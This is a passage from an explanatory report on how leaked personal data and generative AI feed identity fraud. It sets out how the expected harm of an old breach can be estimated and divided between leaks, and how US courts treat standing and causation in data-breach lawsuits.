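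A third group, active from September 2024 to April 2025, also blended its members' faces with those of people whose identity cards were missing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* (2025). It made 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms and opened 19 accounts, according to The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*. *Measures to tackle identity theft of members of public*, the Hong Kong Government's written answer to a legislator in June 2026, confirms the 19 accounts and puts the loans and credit cards at about HK$220,000. According to the same answer, more than HK$190 million in criminal proceeds passed through accounts held by people recruited for the purpose. Access to bank accounts may therefore have been worth more to the group than the loans.

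The Hong Kong cases show that a real person's document and an AI-altered portrait can get through a bank's online checks, often on the first few attempts. The documents were physical cards that people had lost or had stolen from them, so the cases are not evidence that anyone has committed this fraud with leaked scans. They are still a good guide to what a thief could do with such scans, because a good scan would probably have worked as well as the card in an online check, and a buyer of IDScan.net's files would not have needed the card itself.

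### What the FBI counts

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public, received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, gives as the total losses for all IC3 complaints that year.

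| Complaints in 2025 | All complaints | Total losses | Mentioning AI | Losses in those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Romance and false-relationship fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.3 billion | 1,204 | $18.8 million |
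| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7.1 million |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | $186 million | 460 | $1.6 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in complaints that mention AI, but two techniques the FBI describes for it do not require leaked data. Fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once, and they use fake videos of celebrities or chief executives recommending a stock.

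Leaked data should matter most in identity theft, but identity theft makes up a tiny share of the complaints and losses linked to AI, at 460 complaints and $1.6 million. Identity theft complaints overall rose by 48% between 2024 and 2025, from 21,403 to 31,675, but only 1.5% of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Complaints and losses from government impersonation both almost doubled in a year, and under 1% of those complaints mentioned AI. Voice cloning appears mainly in "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025.

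All of these figures are too low, because victims can mention AI only if they noticed or suspected it. When someone uses an altered licence to borrow in another person's name, the victim may learn of the loan from a debt collector and has no way to know how the portrait was made. Many victims also report nothing. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

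The FBI reports $632 million in AI-related investment losses, compared with more than $8 billion in investment losses overall, and treats the gap as proof that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap would look the same if most fraudsters had not used AI, and nobody knows the true share. The FBI's closest figure for cases involving both leaked data and AI is the 1,204 complaints that concern a personal data breach and also mention AI. A complaint may mention AI for any reason, though, and the total doesn't show whether anyone used the leaked data with a generative model.

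### Public posts and fresh phishing

Most impersonators may not need data from a breach. A person's face and voice are often on social media, and a fraudster can ask for a password in a fake message from a bank, which is called phishing. The FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and related impersonation by message in 2025, more than for any other type of crime.

The most costly frauds in the Hong Kong reports fit this explanation. In January 2024, police learned that an employee of a multinational firm had made 15 transfers on instructions from people who appeared to be senior colleagues on video calls, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The firm lost HK$200 million, nearly a thousand times what the card group of 2024 and 2025 obtained in loans and credit cards. Senior executives often appear in recorded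 speeches and interviews, so a fraudster can usually imitate them without stealing anything.

The explanation is strongest for voices and faces, because a public video works as well as a stolen interview. It is much weaker for identity documents, because few people post their driving licence online. Without a leak, forgers can use lost cards, as in Hong Kong, or fake job advertisements that ask applicants to upload their identity documents, but these sources are slow, while a breach can supply millions of documents at once. Social Security numbers are hardly ever public, so leaks and insiders who sell data are the obvious sources.

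A fraud can combine public and leaked material. A caller who clones a teenager's voice from a public video still needs to know the grandmother's telephone number and that the two are related. The number could come from leaked customer records, a data broker or the family's own posts. The voice clone attracts the attention, and no complaint form has a question about the ordinary fact that a leak may have contributed.

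### Why investigators rarely find the source

There is no documented case of leaked recordings being used to clone a voice, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because investigators rarely find out where fraudsters get their material. In the identity theft survey, nearly 74% of victims did not know how the thief had obtained their information. The Hong Kong police told legislators that they keep no breakdown of the methods fraudsters use to misuse identities, and the FBI's tables list complaints by type of crime, without showing where the data came from.

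Linking leaked data to later fraud can take years of investigation, as one well-traced case shows. Ngô Minh Hiếu, a Vietnamese hacker, ran an online store that sold personal data on about 200 million Americans. He got into the accounts of one credit reporting firm through weaknesses in its website, and posed as a private investigator from Singapore to buy access to another company's data. A Secret Service agent lured him to Guam in 2013 and arrested him. Hiếu then let the agent use his email account, and the agent spent two years asking customers why they wanted the data. Most were filing false tax returns to collect the refunds. The US tax authority linked data from the store to nearly 14,000 victims and $65 million in claimed refunds, according to ProPublica.

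That link exists because the seller cooperated and had kept in touch with his buyers by email. Sellers now use encrypted chats, which police cannot easily read. The 14,000 victims are fewer than one in 10,000 of the people whose data was for sale, but the figure covers only one type of fraud and leaves out customers who bought data for other purposes.

More than one thief often takes the same leaked data. In 2020 the security researcher Volodymyr Diachenko left a database open on the internet to see what would happen. The first intrusion came after 8 hours and 35 minutes, and 174 more followed over the next 12 days. Hackers trade what they collect and combine pieces from several sources, so a fraudster may use a name from one leak and a birth date from another.

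Tracing a fraud to its source is even harder when the same data has leaked many times. If someone's Social Security number appeared in five leaks that were equally easy to buy, then without other evidence, each has only a one in five chance of being the source of a later fraud. Researchers measure a small effect for each new breach, perhaps partly because they fail to assign the harm that leaks cause jointly.

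Leaked data sometimes contains evidence of its source, as when scan times in the IDScan.net file names showed Krebs where the files came from. A forged loan application contains no such evidence, and neither does a voice clone. The caller plays only newly generated speech, and the voice could have been copied from a stolen job interview recording or a public wedding video.

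## How should the harm of an old breach be recalculated?

Investigators can rarely trace a fraud to a particular leak, so the harm of an old breach has to be estimated. The estimate goes out of date when thieves get better tools, related data is leaked, or organisations change how they check identity. The measures that companies and journalists usually quote don't account for any of these changes.

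### What the usual measures count

Most breach reports begin with the number of records or people affected. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) estimated that American organisations sent 471.2 million victim notices in six months, more than one for every person in the country. About 275 million came from one breach at the company behind the education platform Canvas, and nobody has confirmed how many of those victims live in the United States.

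A few very large breaches can swing such totals. According to the centre's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report*, incidents rose by 5% between 2024 and 2025, while notices fell by 79%, from 1.37 billion to 279 million. The harm is unlikely to have fallen by as much.

*Should Payment Card Issuers Reissue Cards in Response to a Data Breach?* (Graves, Acquisti and Christin, 2014) reports that known American breaches exposed about 130.8 million payment cards in 2009 and 1.2 million in 2010. Between those years, the number of households with a victim of fraud on an existing credit card fell only from about 5.0 million to 4.6 million. The researchers thought it likely that a huge breach mostly adds to a supply of stolen cards that is already larger than thieves can use.

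The other familiar figure is the average cost to a breached company, which IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts at $4.99 million across 602 organisations. The previous edition, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (IBM and Ponemon Institute, 2025), explains that interviewers asked each organisation what it had spent on detecting the breach, notifying people and responding afterwards, and how much business it had lost. IBM says detection and lost business made up 63% of the total in the 2026 study.

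The remaining 37% includes legal fees, fines and some help for victims, such as credit monitoring. The victims' own losses aren't counted anywhere. A company that pays for its customers' credit monitoring therefore records a more expensive breach than one that offers them nothing.

IBM also reports that a quarter of malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", and that these cost $6 million on average. The term refers to attackers using deepfakes or AI-written malware during the attack, so the figures don't cover what anyone did with the stolen data later.

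Some people divide a breach's cost to the company by the number of records and apply the result to other breaches. The 2025 study covered only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records. It warned readers not to use its cost per record for breaches of millions of records, and said its sampling methods were not scientific. Cyentia's *Exaggeration per record* tested a single cost per record on breaches within the study's size range. The estimate had about a 74% chance of being wrong by at least 100%, and a 37% chance of being wrong by at least 1,000%. Cyentia, a research firm, promotes its own method for estimating losses, but the 2025 study's warnings also give reason to doubt such estimates.

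Alkarmi and colleagues counted extra identity thefts in the months after a breach to get their lower bounds. Such a count at least measures harm to victims, but it leaves out later misuse.

### A formula that can be updated

A better estimate adds up the expected harm year by year:

expected harm = Σ *N* × *m*ₜ × *L*ₜ

*N* is the number of people exposed. The misuse probability *m*ₜ is the chance that a leaked record is used against its subject in year *t*, and *L*ₜ is the average loss when that happens. The sum covers every year in the estimate. An estimate of the harm added by one breach should count in *m*ₜ only misuse that would not have happened without that breach.

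The misuse probability has two parts:

*m*ₜ = *a*ₜ × *s*ₜ

Here *a*ₜ is the chance that someone tries to use the record that year, and *s*ₜ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Four things change these numbers:

- **The type of data.** A bank that replaces a leaked card, which Graves and colleagues estimate costs about $10, brings *s* close to zero for every later year. Nobody can do the same for a face or a date of birth.
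- **What else has leaked.** A matching item from another breach raises *s* where a check requires both. But millions of additional records lower *a* for each person, because thieves have only so much time.
- **The available tools.** A cheap tool raises *a* by letting one thief make more attempts, and a better one raises *s*.
- **How organisations check identity.** A stricter check lowers *s*, and may also lower *a* if thieves give up and look for easier targets.

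Separating the chance of an attempt from the chance that it succeeds also shows how two leaks can be complements even when the market for stolen data is saturated. A matching pair may make each attempt much more likely to succeed, while the glut of records makes an attempt against any particular person less likely.

### A new tool in year four

Suppose a breach exposes ten million people (all numbers here are invented). In the first year, 0.4% of the records are misused, and this share halves every year as people change the details they can and thieves turn to newer data. Each case costs $1,000. The first year's harm is 10,000,000 × 0.004 × $1,000 = $40 million, and the five-year total is $77.5 million.

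Now suppose a new tool, such as a cheap way to make matching faces and voices, appears at the start of year four. It increases the misuse probability from 0.05% to 0.2%, and the yearly decline stops. The total rises to $110 million.

| Year | Misuse probability as forecast | Harm as forecast | Harm with a new tool in year four | Harm with better checks in year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
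| 2 | 0.2% | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 3 | 0.1% | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 4 | 0.05% | $5 million | $20 million | $1.25 million |
| 5 | 0.025% | $2.5 million | $20 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | | $77.5 million | $110 million | $71.9 million |

The total rises by 42%, but the harm still to come at the start of year four rises more than fivefold, from $7.5 million to $40 million. Only this remaining harm matters for a decision made then, because the other $70 million has already happened. A protection that cost $15 million and prevented all the remaining harm would be worth its cost only under the new forecast.

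The choice of five years also becomes important. Under the original forecast, all the years after the fifth would add only $2.5 million in total. With the new tool, each further year would add $20 million, bringing the ten-year total to $210 million. Real misuse would eventually fall as people died, documents expired and organisations adapted, but the forecast would still need to include the later years.

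### Better checks and repeated leaks

The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which organisations improve their checks at the start of year four and cut misuse to a quarter of the forecast. The total falls to $71.9 million. The saving is small because most of the harm has already happened by then. Even perfect checks from year four would save only $7.5 million, compared with the $32.5 million that the new tool added.

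This imbalance comes from the assumption that misuse halves every year. If misuse had stayed at 0.4%, harm in years four and five would have totaled $80 million, and better checks could have prevented much of it. A slower decline is plausible for permanent data such as faces and birth dates, so late checks may still be worthwhile for them.

Saturation can reduce the harm a breach adds without reducing what victims lose. Suppose that a second company leaks the same records about the same ten million people at the start of year two, and that either copy is good enough for a thief. If thieves make no more attempts than before, the victims still lose $77.5 million over five years. But thieves would have had the data from year two even without the first breach, so that breach added only the first year's $40 million. The second breach added nothing, because the first copy was already out.

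The two companies' separate contributions add up to $40 million of the $77.5 million. Each can truthfully argue that the remaining $37.5 million would have happened without it. The estimated harm from one more breach can therefore be low even when victims' losses are large.

### Dividing harm between two breaches

Lawyers often ask whether harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. That test assigns too little harm when two leaks are substitutes, as with the duplicated records, and too much when they are complements. In another invented example, leak A alone does 10 units of harm, leak B alone does 20, and both together do 60. Without A the harm would have been 20, so the but-for test assigns 40 to A. Without B it would have been 10, so the test assigns 50 to B. The two shares add to 90, although the total harm is only 60.

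The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the leaks could have happened:

| Order | Harm added by A | Harm added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 50 |
| B, then A | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 25 | 35 |

The shares add up to 60. With *n* leaks, leak *i* receives

share of *i* = Σ [(*k* − 1)! (*n* − *k*)! / *n*!] × [harm(*S*) − harm(*S* without *i*)]

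The sum covers every group *S* of leaks that includes *i*, and *k* is the number of leaks in the group. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, this is the only rule that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the total, and a leak that adds no harm must get no share. Leaks with identical effects must get equal shares. If the harm is the sum of two parts, dividing each part and adding the results must give the same shares as dividing the whole. For the duplicated records, the rule assigns $58.75 million to the first company and $18.75 million to the second, for a total of $77.5 million.

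Ferey and Dehez (*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, 2016) apply the idea to injuries caused by several parties, such as a surgeon who worsens an accident victim's injuries, or several firms that exposed a worker to asbestos over time. They argue that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches the method in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law. That method first divides harm by who caused it, then divides any harm that can't be separated this way according to each party's responsibility.

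In the invented example, A's holder would owe 10 and B's holder 20 for the harm each leak does alone. The other 30 units exist only because both leaked. Splitting those 30 equally gives the same 25 and 35 as before. If a court thought B's holder had been twice as careless, it could split the 30 as 10 and 20, so A's holder would owe 20 and B's holder 40.

The main argument against averaging is that the order of the leaks is usually known. If A leaked in 2019 and B in 2026, only B's holder could have known which data its leak would combine with. Charging each company for the harm its leak added at the time would give A's holder 10 and B's holder 50. But a company that leaked early would then pay nothing extra when its data made a later breach much worse, so it would have less reason to limit the damage from its own leak. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) finds that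 Shapley shares give the best incentives when the parties act at the same time. Breached companies rarely do, so the result only partly supports using Shapley shares here.

Averaging also requires a harm estimate for every combination of leaks. Two leaks need three estimates, ten leaks need 1,023, and twenty need more than a million. The rule is practical for a few leaks that are clearly more harmful together, such as a licence scan from one company and voice recordings from another, but impractical for someone whose details are in dozens of old leaks.

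### What a sum of money leaves out

The average loss in the formula depends on whose losses it includes. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Prevalence of Identity Theft in the United States* gives an average direct loss of $880 in 2021, which includes stolen money that banks later refunded. Alkarmi and colleagues' estimate for the same year, $296 per victim, leaves out refunded money. A refund moves the loss to the bank without removing it, so the larger figure is the better starting point for estimating harm to society.

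Lost time is fairly easy to price. Alkarmi and colleagues valued the hours victims spent on repairs at the average wage, which came to about $138 per victim in 2021. Such averages understate the loss for victims whose cases take much longer to resolve. Claims Journal's *Statistics Indicate 1 in 14 Fell Prey to Identity Theft in 2012* (2013) reports that most victims cleared up the problem within a day, but one in ten needed more than a month.

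Fear is much harder to price. Among 2012 victims, 47% of those who spent six months or more repairing the damage suffered severe distress, compared with 4% of those who spent a day or less. Long repairs may cause distress, or the worst thefts may cause both distress and long repairs. In 2021, one victim in ten was severely distressed, but health costs added only 80 cents per victim to the estimate by Alkarmi and colleagues. Those costs covered only the typical price of medical visits, counselling and medication for victims who sought them. Even if all that money had gone to severely distressed victims, it would come to about $8 each, which is too little for the harm they suffered.

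These surveys also measure identity theft, so they miss people who worry about their leaked data but are never defrauded. They miss people whose photographs were used in sexualised deepfakes too, because nobody used those people's identities to get money.

An average loss barely reflects the danger to people in hiding. If 1,000 of the ten million people in the invented breach are hiding from a violent partner, they are 0.01% of the total, so their risk has little effect on the average even if it is valued highly. It makes more sense to report such dangers alongside the financial total, giving the number of people at risk and describing what could happen to them. Counting those people would be awkward, though, because a company's list of customers in hiding would be extremely dangerous if it leaked.

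### Which numbers are known

A breached company can often count the people exposed, but outsiders often have no figure. Alkarmi and colleagues found no record count for 13,808 of the 39,794 American breaches in their data, even after adding reports from other sources. Outsiders also struggle to judge whether a thief was after the data or someone had left it exposed, because only 24% of breach notices in the first half of 2026 explained how the attack happened, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center.

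Misuse probability is far less certain than the average loss. Graves and colleagues estimated the expected fraud cost of a stolen credit card that the bank doesn't replace:

| Input | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a thief misuses the card | 0.05% | 0.56% | 6.05% |
| Loss per fraud, including the victim's time | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| Expected cost per card | $0.41 | $7.50 | $109 |

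The highest estimate of the loss is less than twice the lowest, but the highest estimate of the probability of misuse is about 120 times the lowest. At the best estimate, waiting for fraud costs the bank less than a $10 replacement card, but at the high end replacing the card is clearly better. Much of the uncertainty comes from two inputs that are still poorly measured: how many cards leak and what share of card fraud begins with a breach. The estimates use a range of 5% to 15% for that share.

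Those estimates are for credit cards, which have some of the best fraud records of any type of leaked data. No comparable figure exists for faces, voices or licence scans. How fast misuse declines is also unknown, and Alkarmi and colleagues called the rate they chose arbitrary. Nobody has measured how much a new generative model changes the probability of misuse, so the quadrupling in the example is a guess.

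It would be hard to fill these gaps with ordinary surveys. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) estimates that about 9% of US residents aged 16 or older become victims in a year. If researchers surveyed 10,000 people from the invented breach and 10,000 others, about 900 in each group would report identity theft regardless of the breach. The breach would add 40 more to the exposed group in its first year, but chance alone typically makes two such groups differ by about 40. In year four the breach would add only 5, and researchers would need about 2.6 million people in each group to make that effect twice as large as the typical chance difference.

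Only about 0.6% of Americans had someone open a new account in their name in 2021, so a study that counted only this kind of misuse could use smaller groups. If all the misuse in the example took this form, about 190,000 people in each group would be enough. Credit reference agencies already hold files on most American adults, so they could make the comparison every year without a survey if breached companies told them whose data had leaked. This would mean sharing another list of victims, which the agencies would have to delete after matching the names.

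Companies could also measure attempts directly by adding invented customers to their databases, each with a phone number and email address that only the company monitors. Security teams already use such decoys to detect intruders. If someone called one of those numbers six years after a breach, the company would know that its data was still in use, and a recording of the call might reveal a synthetic voice. Decoys can't show how often attempts succeed, because invented customers have no bank accounts or relatives to target.

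Only the organisations that run identity checks can supply the success rate. When a bank discovers that someone opened an account with another person's licence, it could record whether the image had been altered, which check accepted it and which known leaks contained that licence. With a few years of such records, researchers could estimate how likely each type of data is to be misused and whether that likelihood rose after a new tool appeared.

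## Do courts recognise a risk that grows after the breach?

An estimate of future misuse helps a breach victim in court only if judges count that risk as an injury. Most large American breach cases are in federal courts, where a plaintiff must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that a court could remedy. Judges decide this before they consider whether the company was careless. A future injury can count if it is imminent, so a victim's standing may depend heavily on how judges define "imminent."

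### From *Clapper* to *TransUnion*

The Supreme Court set a demanding test in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a surveillance law because their work involved talking to foreigners whom the government was likely to monitor. Some had travelled abroad to meet contacts in person instead. The Court ruled by five votes to four that they lacked standing, because the interception they feared was not "certainly impending". It also ruled that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a speculative one. Breached companies have since used that argument against customers who paid for credit monitoring.

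*Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) concerned a people-search website that had wrongly described Thomas Robins as a well-off married man with a graduate degree. The Supreme Court held that a company's violation of a statute does not by itself give someone standing to sue. The violation must also cause concrete harm, although a risk of real harm can sometimes be concrete enough.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made it harder to claim damages for a risk of harm. A credit reference agency had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose files it had sent to other businesses could sue. The other 6,332 could not claim damages for the risk that their files might have been sent too. The Court compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, and who can't sue over the danger she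 was in.

That comparison fits leaked data badly because the woman's risk ended when she got home, while a leaked licence scan stays in circulation and a better tool can raise the risk years later. The Court said that someone facing imminent harm can ask for an injunction, but an injunction against a breached company can't make the thieves return the data.

### Stolen data that nobody has misused yet

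Regional appeals courts, called circuits, disagree about whether people can sue when thieves have taken their data but not yet used it. After two rulings in 2017, PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* counted five circuits that had found the risk of future fraud was not enough to sue and four that thought it could be. Several have since changed position. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (Richardson, 2025), the Fourth Circuit reviewed many of the leading cases and sided with the stricter courts.

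| Case | Circuit | Leaked data | Standing based on future misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015) | Seventh | Payment card numbers | Yes |
| *Beck v. McDonald* (2017) | Fourth | Patients' records on a stolen laptop and in stolen boxes | No |
| *Attias v. CareFirst* (2017) | D.C. | Names and health insurance numbers | Yes |
| *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023) | Second | Names and Social Security numbers | Yes |
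| *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023) | First | Detailed pharmacy records | Yes |
| *Baysal v. Midvale* (2023) | Seventh | Driving licence numbers | No |
| *Holmes* (2025) | Fourth | Driving licence numbers | No, but two plaintiffs could sue over a dark web listing |

The *Holmes* plaintiffs alleged that hackers had used an insurer's website for a kind of linkage attack. When someone entered a person's name, address and birth date, the site filled in that person's driving licence number, and the hackers collected nearly 3 million of these numbers. Two of the four plaintiffs found their numbers on the dark web. Judge Richardson compared their loss to the harm of having private facts publicised, which American law has long recognised, and let them seek damages for it. He didn't think it mattered that a buyer had to pay to see one of the numbers, since people pay for newspapers too. The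 court dismissed the other two plaintiffs' claims because they could show only that the hackers had their numbers.

All the plaintiffs failed on the risk of future impersonation. In *Beck* the Fourth Circuit had ruled that even a 33% chance of identity theft fell far short of a "substantial risk", so the *Holmes* plaintiffs had to show a higher risk. Richardson noted that a thief still had to obtain that particular number, combine it with enough of the person's other details, and do both before the number changed.

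The second of those steps turns the mosaic argument against the victims, who had explained that thieves build profiles from several breaches. The judge took the need to build a profile as a reason to doubt that harm was near. For many Americans, much of that profile already exists, because their birth dates and Social Security numbers are for sale. A plaintiff who named the earlier leaks could make this point, though the court would still want some reason to think a thief would choose that plaintiff. The third step is no obstacle to someone who wants to use a leaked face or voice, because neither changes when a licence is renewed.

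Hardly any breach could meet the 33% test. The lower-bound estimates by Alkarmi and colleagues implied fewer than one extra victim for every 100 leaked records. Even a constant 1% chance of misuse each year would take about 40 years to add up to 33%, and the legal question is about the near future. The test also ignores the size of the loss. A hypothetical 40% chance of losing $100 would pass, with an expected loss of $40, while a 0.5% chance of losing $100,000 would fail, with an expected loss of $500. In a footnote, Richardson raised the possibility that a substantial risk depends on expected value and not on probability alone, but he took no position because *Beck* bound the court.

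Courts in other recent cases have also looked for evidence of misuse. A federal judge in Georgia dismissed a claim because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged any misuse of the stolen data, such as its appearance for sale on the dark web, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). State courts don't have to apply the federal standing rules, but their own law may lead to the same result. A Massachusetts appeals court has required "cognizable damage" for a negligence claim over a 2020 ransomware attack, according to Constangy's *“Cognizable damage” required for data breach claims*.

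The Supreme Court had a chance to resolve the disagreement in *Holmes*, but the two sides settled and the Court dismissed the petition at their request in May 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026). The Fourth Circuit's ruling therefore stands.

The data leaked in these cases was text, and none of the judges weighed the risk of a cloned voice or a deepfake. *Patel v. Facebook* (2019) is probably the closest an appeals court has come to doing so. In that case, the Ninth Circuit let users sue over face templates that Facebook had made from their photographs without consent. The court reasoned that someone might use a template to recognise a person in surveillance footage or to unlock their phone. But nobody had stolen the templates, and the ruling came before *TransUnion*.

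### Risk and anxiety as injuries

Solove and Danielle Citron, another American law professor, argue in *Risk and Anxiety* (2018) that judges look for harm that a person can see or has already suffered, and so overlook a breach victim's higher risk of fraud, reason to worry about it, and any money or time spent on protection. They want judges to ask how likely and how serious the future injury is, how sensitive the data is, and whether the victim's precautions were reasonable. To assess anxiety, judges would ask whether a reasonable person in the victim's position would feel it.

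Their argument relies on showing that courts already compensate people for risk in other areas. Some American states make polluters pay for medical monitoring, which is regular testing of people who have been exposed to a toxic substance but are not yet ill. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), New Jersey's highest court awarded these costs to residents whose well water had been contaminated by a landfill. Credit monitoring after a breach serves a similar purpose. In *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), a surgical error had left a woman with an 8% to 16% chance of a future bowel obstruction. Connecticut's highest court held that she could recover for that risk in proportion to its likelihood, a calculation that the 33% test rules out.

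These cases are imperfect analogies for data breaches. Petriello already had an injured bowel, so the court was compensating a future risk on top of a present injury. The New Jersey court awarded the cost of the tests but refused damages for an unquantified higher risk of disease. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused a lump sum for monitoring to a railway worker who had breathed asbestos for years but had no symptoms, partly because tens of millions of people may have had some similar exposure.

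That concern about numbers is stronger for breaches. If each of the 13 million people in IDScan.net's lower estimate received $100, the company would owe $1.3 billion, and it might go bankrupt before people who were later defrauded could claim anything. Defenders of broader liability can answer that a company's liability should grow with the number of licence scans it holds, or it will have too little reason to protect the scans.

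Valuing the risk is also hard, since even the estimates for stolen credit cards vary enormously. Richardson held that lost time and distress could support a damages claim only alongside a separate imminent harm, because anyone can spend a few minutes checking an account, and a company can hardly disprove a claim of anxiety. But JD Supra's *Two Years After Webb* names several lower courts in the First Circuit that have accepted lost time as an injury, including the court handling the MOVEit breach litigation.

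When companies do pay, each victim gets very little. Law360's *Cold Storage Co. To Pay $5.25M To Settle Data Breach Lawsuit* reports a settlement covering nearly 225,000 workers, or about $23 each before lawyers' fees. A Cornerstone Research survey cited by ComplianceHub found typical payments of $1 to $5 per person in settlements from 2018 to 2021. In a case over a breach at the software vendor Accellion, a judge limited the certified class to nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a wrong without measuring a loss. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that the judge kept this limit after the plaintiffs brought in a new expert. Small payments may still deter companies if the total is large, but they do little for the few victims who suffer most.

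### Five leaks and one fraud

A victim who has already lost money still has to connect the loss to the defendant. *Santos-Pagán v. Bayamon Medical Center* (Montecalvo, 2026) arose from a 2019 ransomware attack on a Puerto Rico hospital that exposed data on 522,493 patients. One of them, Betzaida Santos Pagán, found that someone had opened a mobile phone account in her name, and she spent about $800 repairing her credit score. The First Circuit accepted this as an injury but dismissed her case in June 2026 because she could not plausibly trace it to the hospital.

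Judge Montecalvo, who wrote the opinion, compared Santos Pagán's complaint with the one in *Webb*, where a thief had filed a false tax return about a year after the breach. Santos Pagán never stated when the phone account was opened, and she seems to have discovered it more than four years after the attack. She did not claim to be careful with her personal data, which would have made another source for the data less likely. She also did not show that the hospital's files contained the information a fraudster needs to open a phone account.

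The second and third points are reasonable questions about evidence. The first is a problem for anyone harmed by old data. A long gap does make it more likely that the data came from another source, because more breaches happen in the meantime. But a birth date stolen in 2019 is just as useful to a fraudster in 2026, and a voice recording stolen in 2019 is more useful. *Beck* had gone further and treated the risk itself as "more and more speculative" as a breach gets older, which is often wrong for permanent data.

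The calculation behind these disputes is simple if a fraudster used only one leak. The chance that leak *i* was the source is

*P*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / Σ *w*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ measures how likely leak *j* was to lead to this particular fraud, and the sum covers every leak of the victim's data. With five equally available leaks of one Social Security number, each has a 20% chance. A civil plaintiff must usually show that the defendant more probably than not caused the loss, so the victim could lose against all five holders, even though one of them was certainly the source. If the fraudster used a licence image that only one of the five had leaked, the other weights fall almost to zero and the claim becomes strong.

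For standing, an injury need only be "fairly traceable" to the defendant, which is a looser link than plaintiffs must prove to win their case. In *Remijas*, the retailer Neiman Marcus argued that its customers' card numbers might have come from another company's breach. The Seventh Circuit replied that where several companies could have exposed the data, tort law has long allowed courts to make each defendant prove that it was not the cause. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) describes a Michigan case in which the judge accepted that the injury was traceable, which gave the plaintiffs standing, but dismissed the claim because they had not adequately alleged causation.

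American courts have occasionally relaxed the rules of proof when a victim can't identify who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly and a pellet hit a man's eye, so California's highest court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court divided liability for a harmful pregnancy drug according to each manufacturer's share of the market. A court could similarly charge each of the five holders a fifth of the loss. But those manufacturers all made the same drug, whereas leaks differ in content and some breached companies were not careless.

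Harm is easier to trace in one respect when leaks complement each other. If a fraudster needed a recording from one company and a Social Security number from another, the fraud is traceable to both leaks, and a court can divide the loss by Shapley shares or some other rule. But a victim would need to know which data the fraudster used, and judges may look only at what each breach contained. In *Holmes*, one plaintiff complained of more spam calls, and the courts rejected the link because the leaked data did not include telephone numbers. In August 2026, a Maryland judge dismissed the claims of all 17 plaintiffs against a health technology company, according to Mealey's *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (2026). Six had described specific harms, but none had tied them closely enough to the breach or to data the company held.

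### Claims that expire first

American law also limits how long a victim has to sue. The period for a negligence claim is often two or three years, and Louisiana, where victims have sued IDScan.net, has allowed two years for most such claims since July 2024. In many states the period begins when the victim discovers the injury, or should have discovered it, so a breach notice can start it long before anyone misuses the data.

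Suppose a scan of a driving licence leaks in 2026 and a new tool makes it useful to fraudsters in 2031. If the victim sues in 2026, a federal court that applies standing rules strictly may find no injury and dismiss the case. If the victim waits until 2031, the company can argue that a two-year time limit ran out in 2028. The victim's best reply is that the law can't treat the injury as absent for standing and present for the time limit. That is logical, but federal judges decide standing and state law usually sets the time limit, so the two rules don't have to be consistent.

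In asbestos cases, many states let a worker sue over scarred lungs and then sue again if cancer develops, because they treat the cancer as a new injury with its own filing deadline. Courts could do the same for breaches by treating an impersonation as a separate injury from the original exposure. The victim would still have to trace the fraud to a breach many years earlier, which Santos Pagán could not do after four years.

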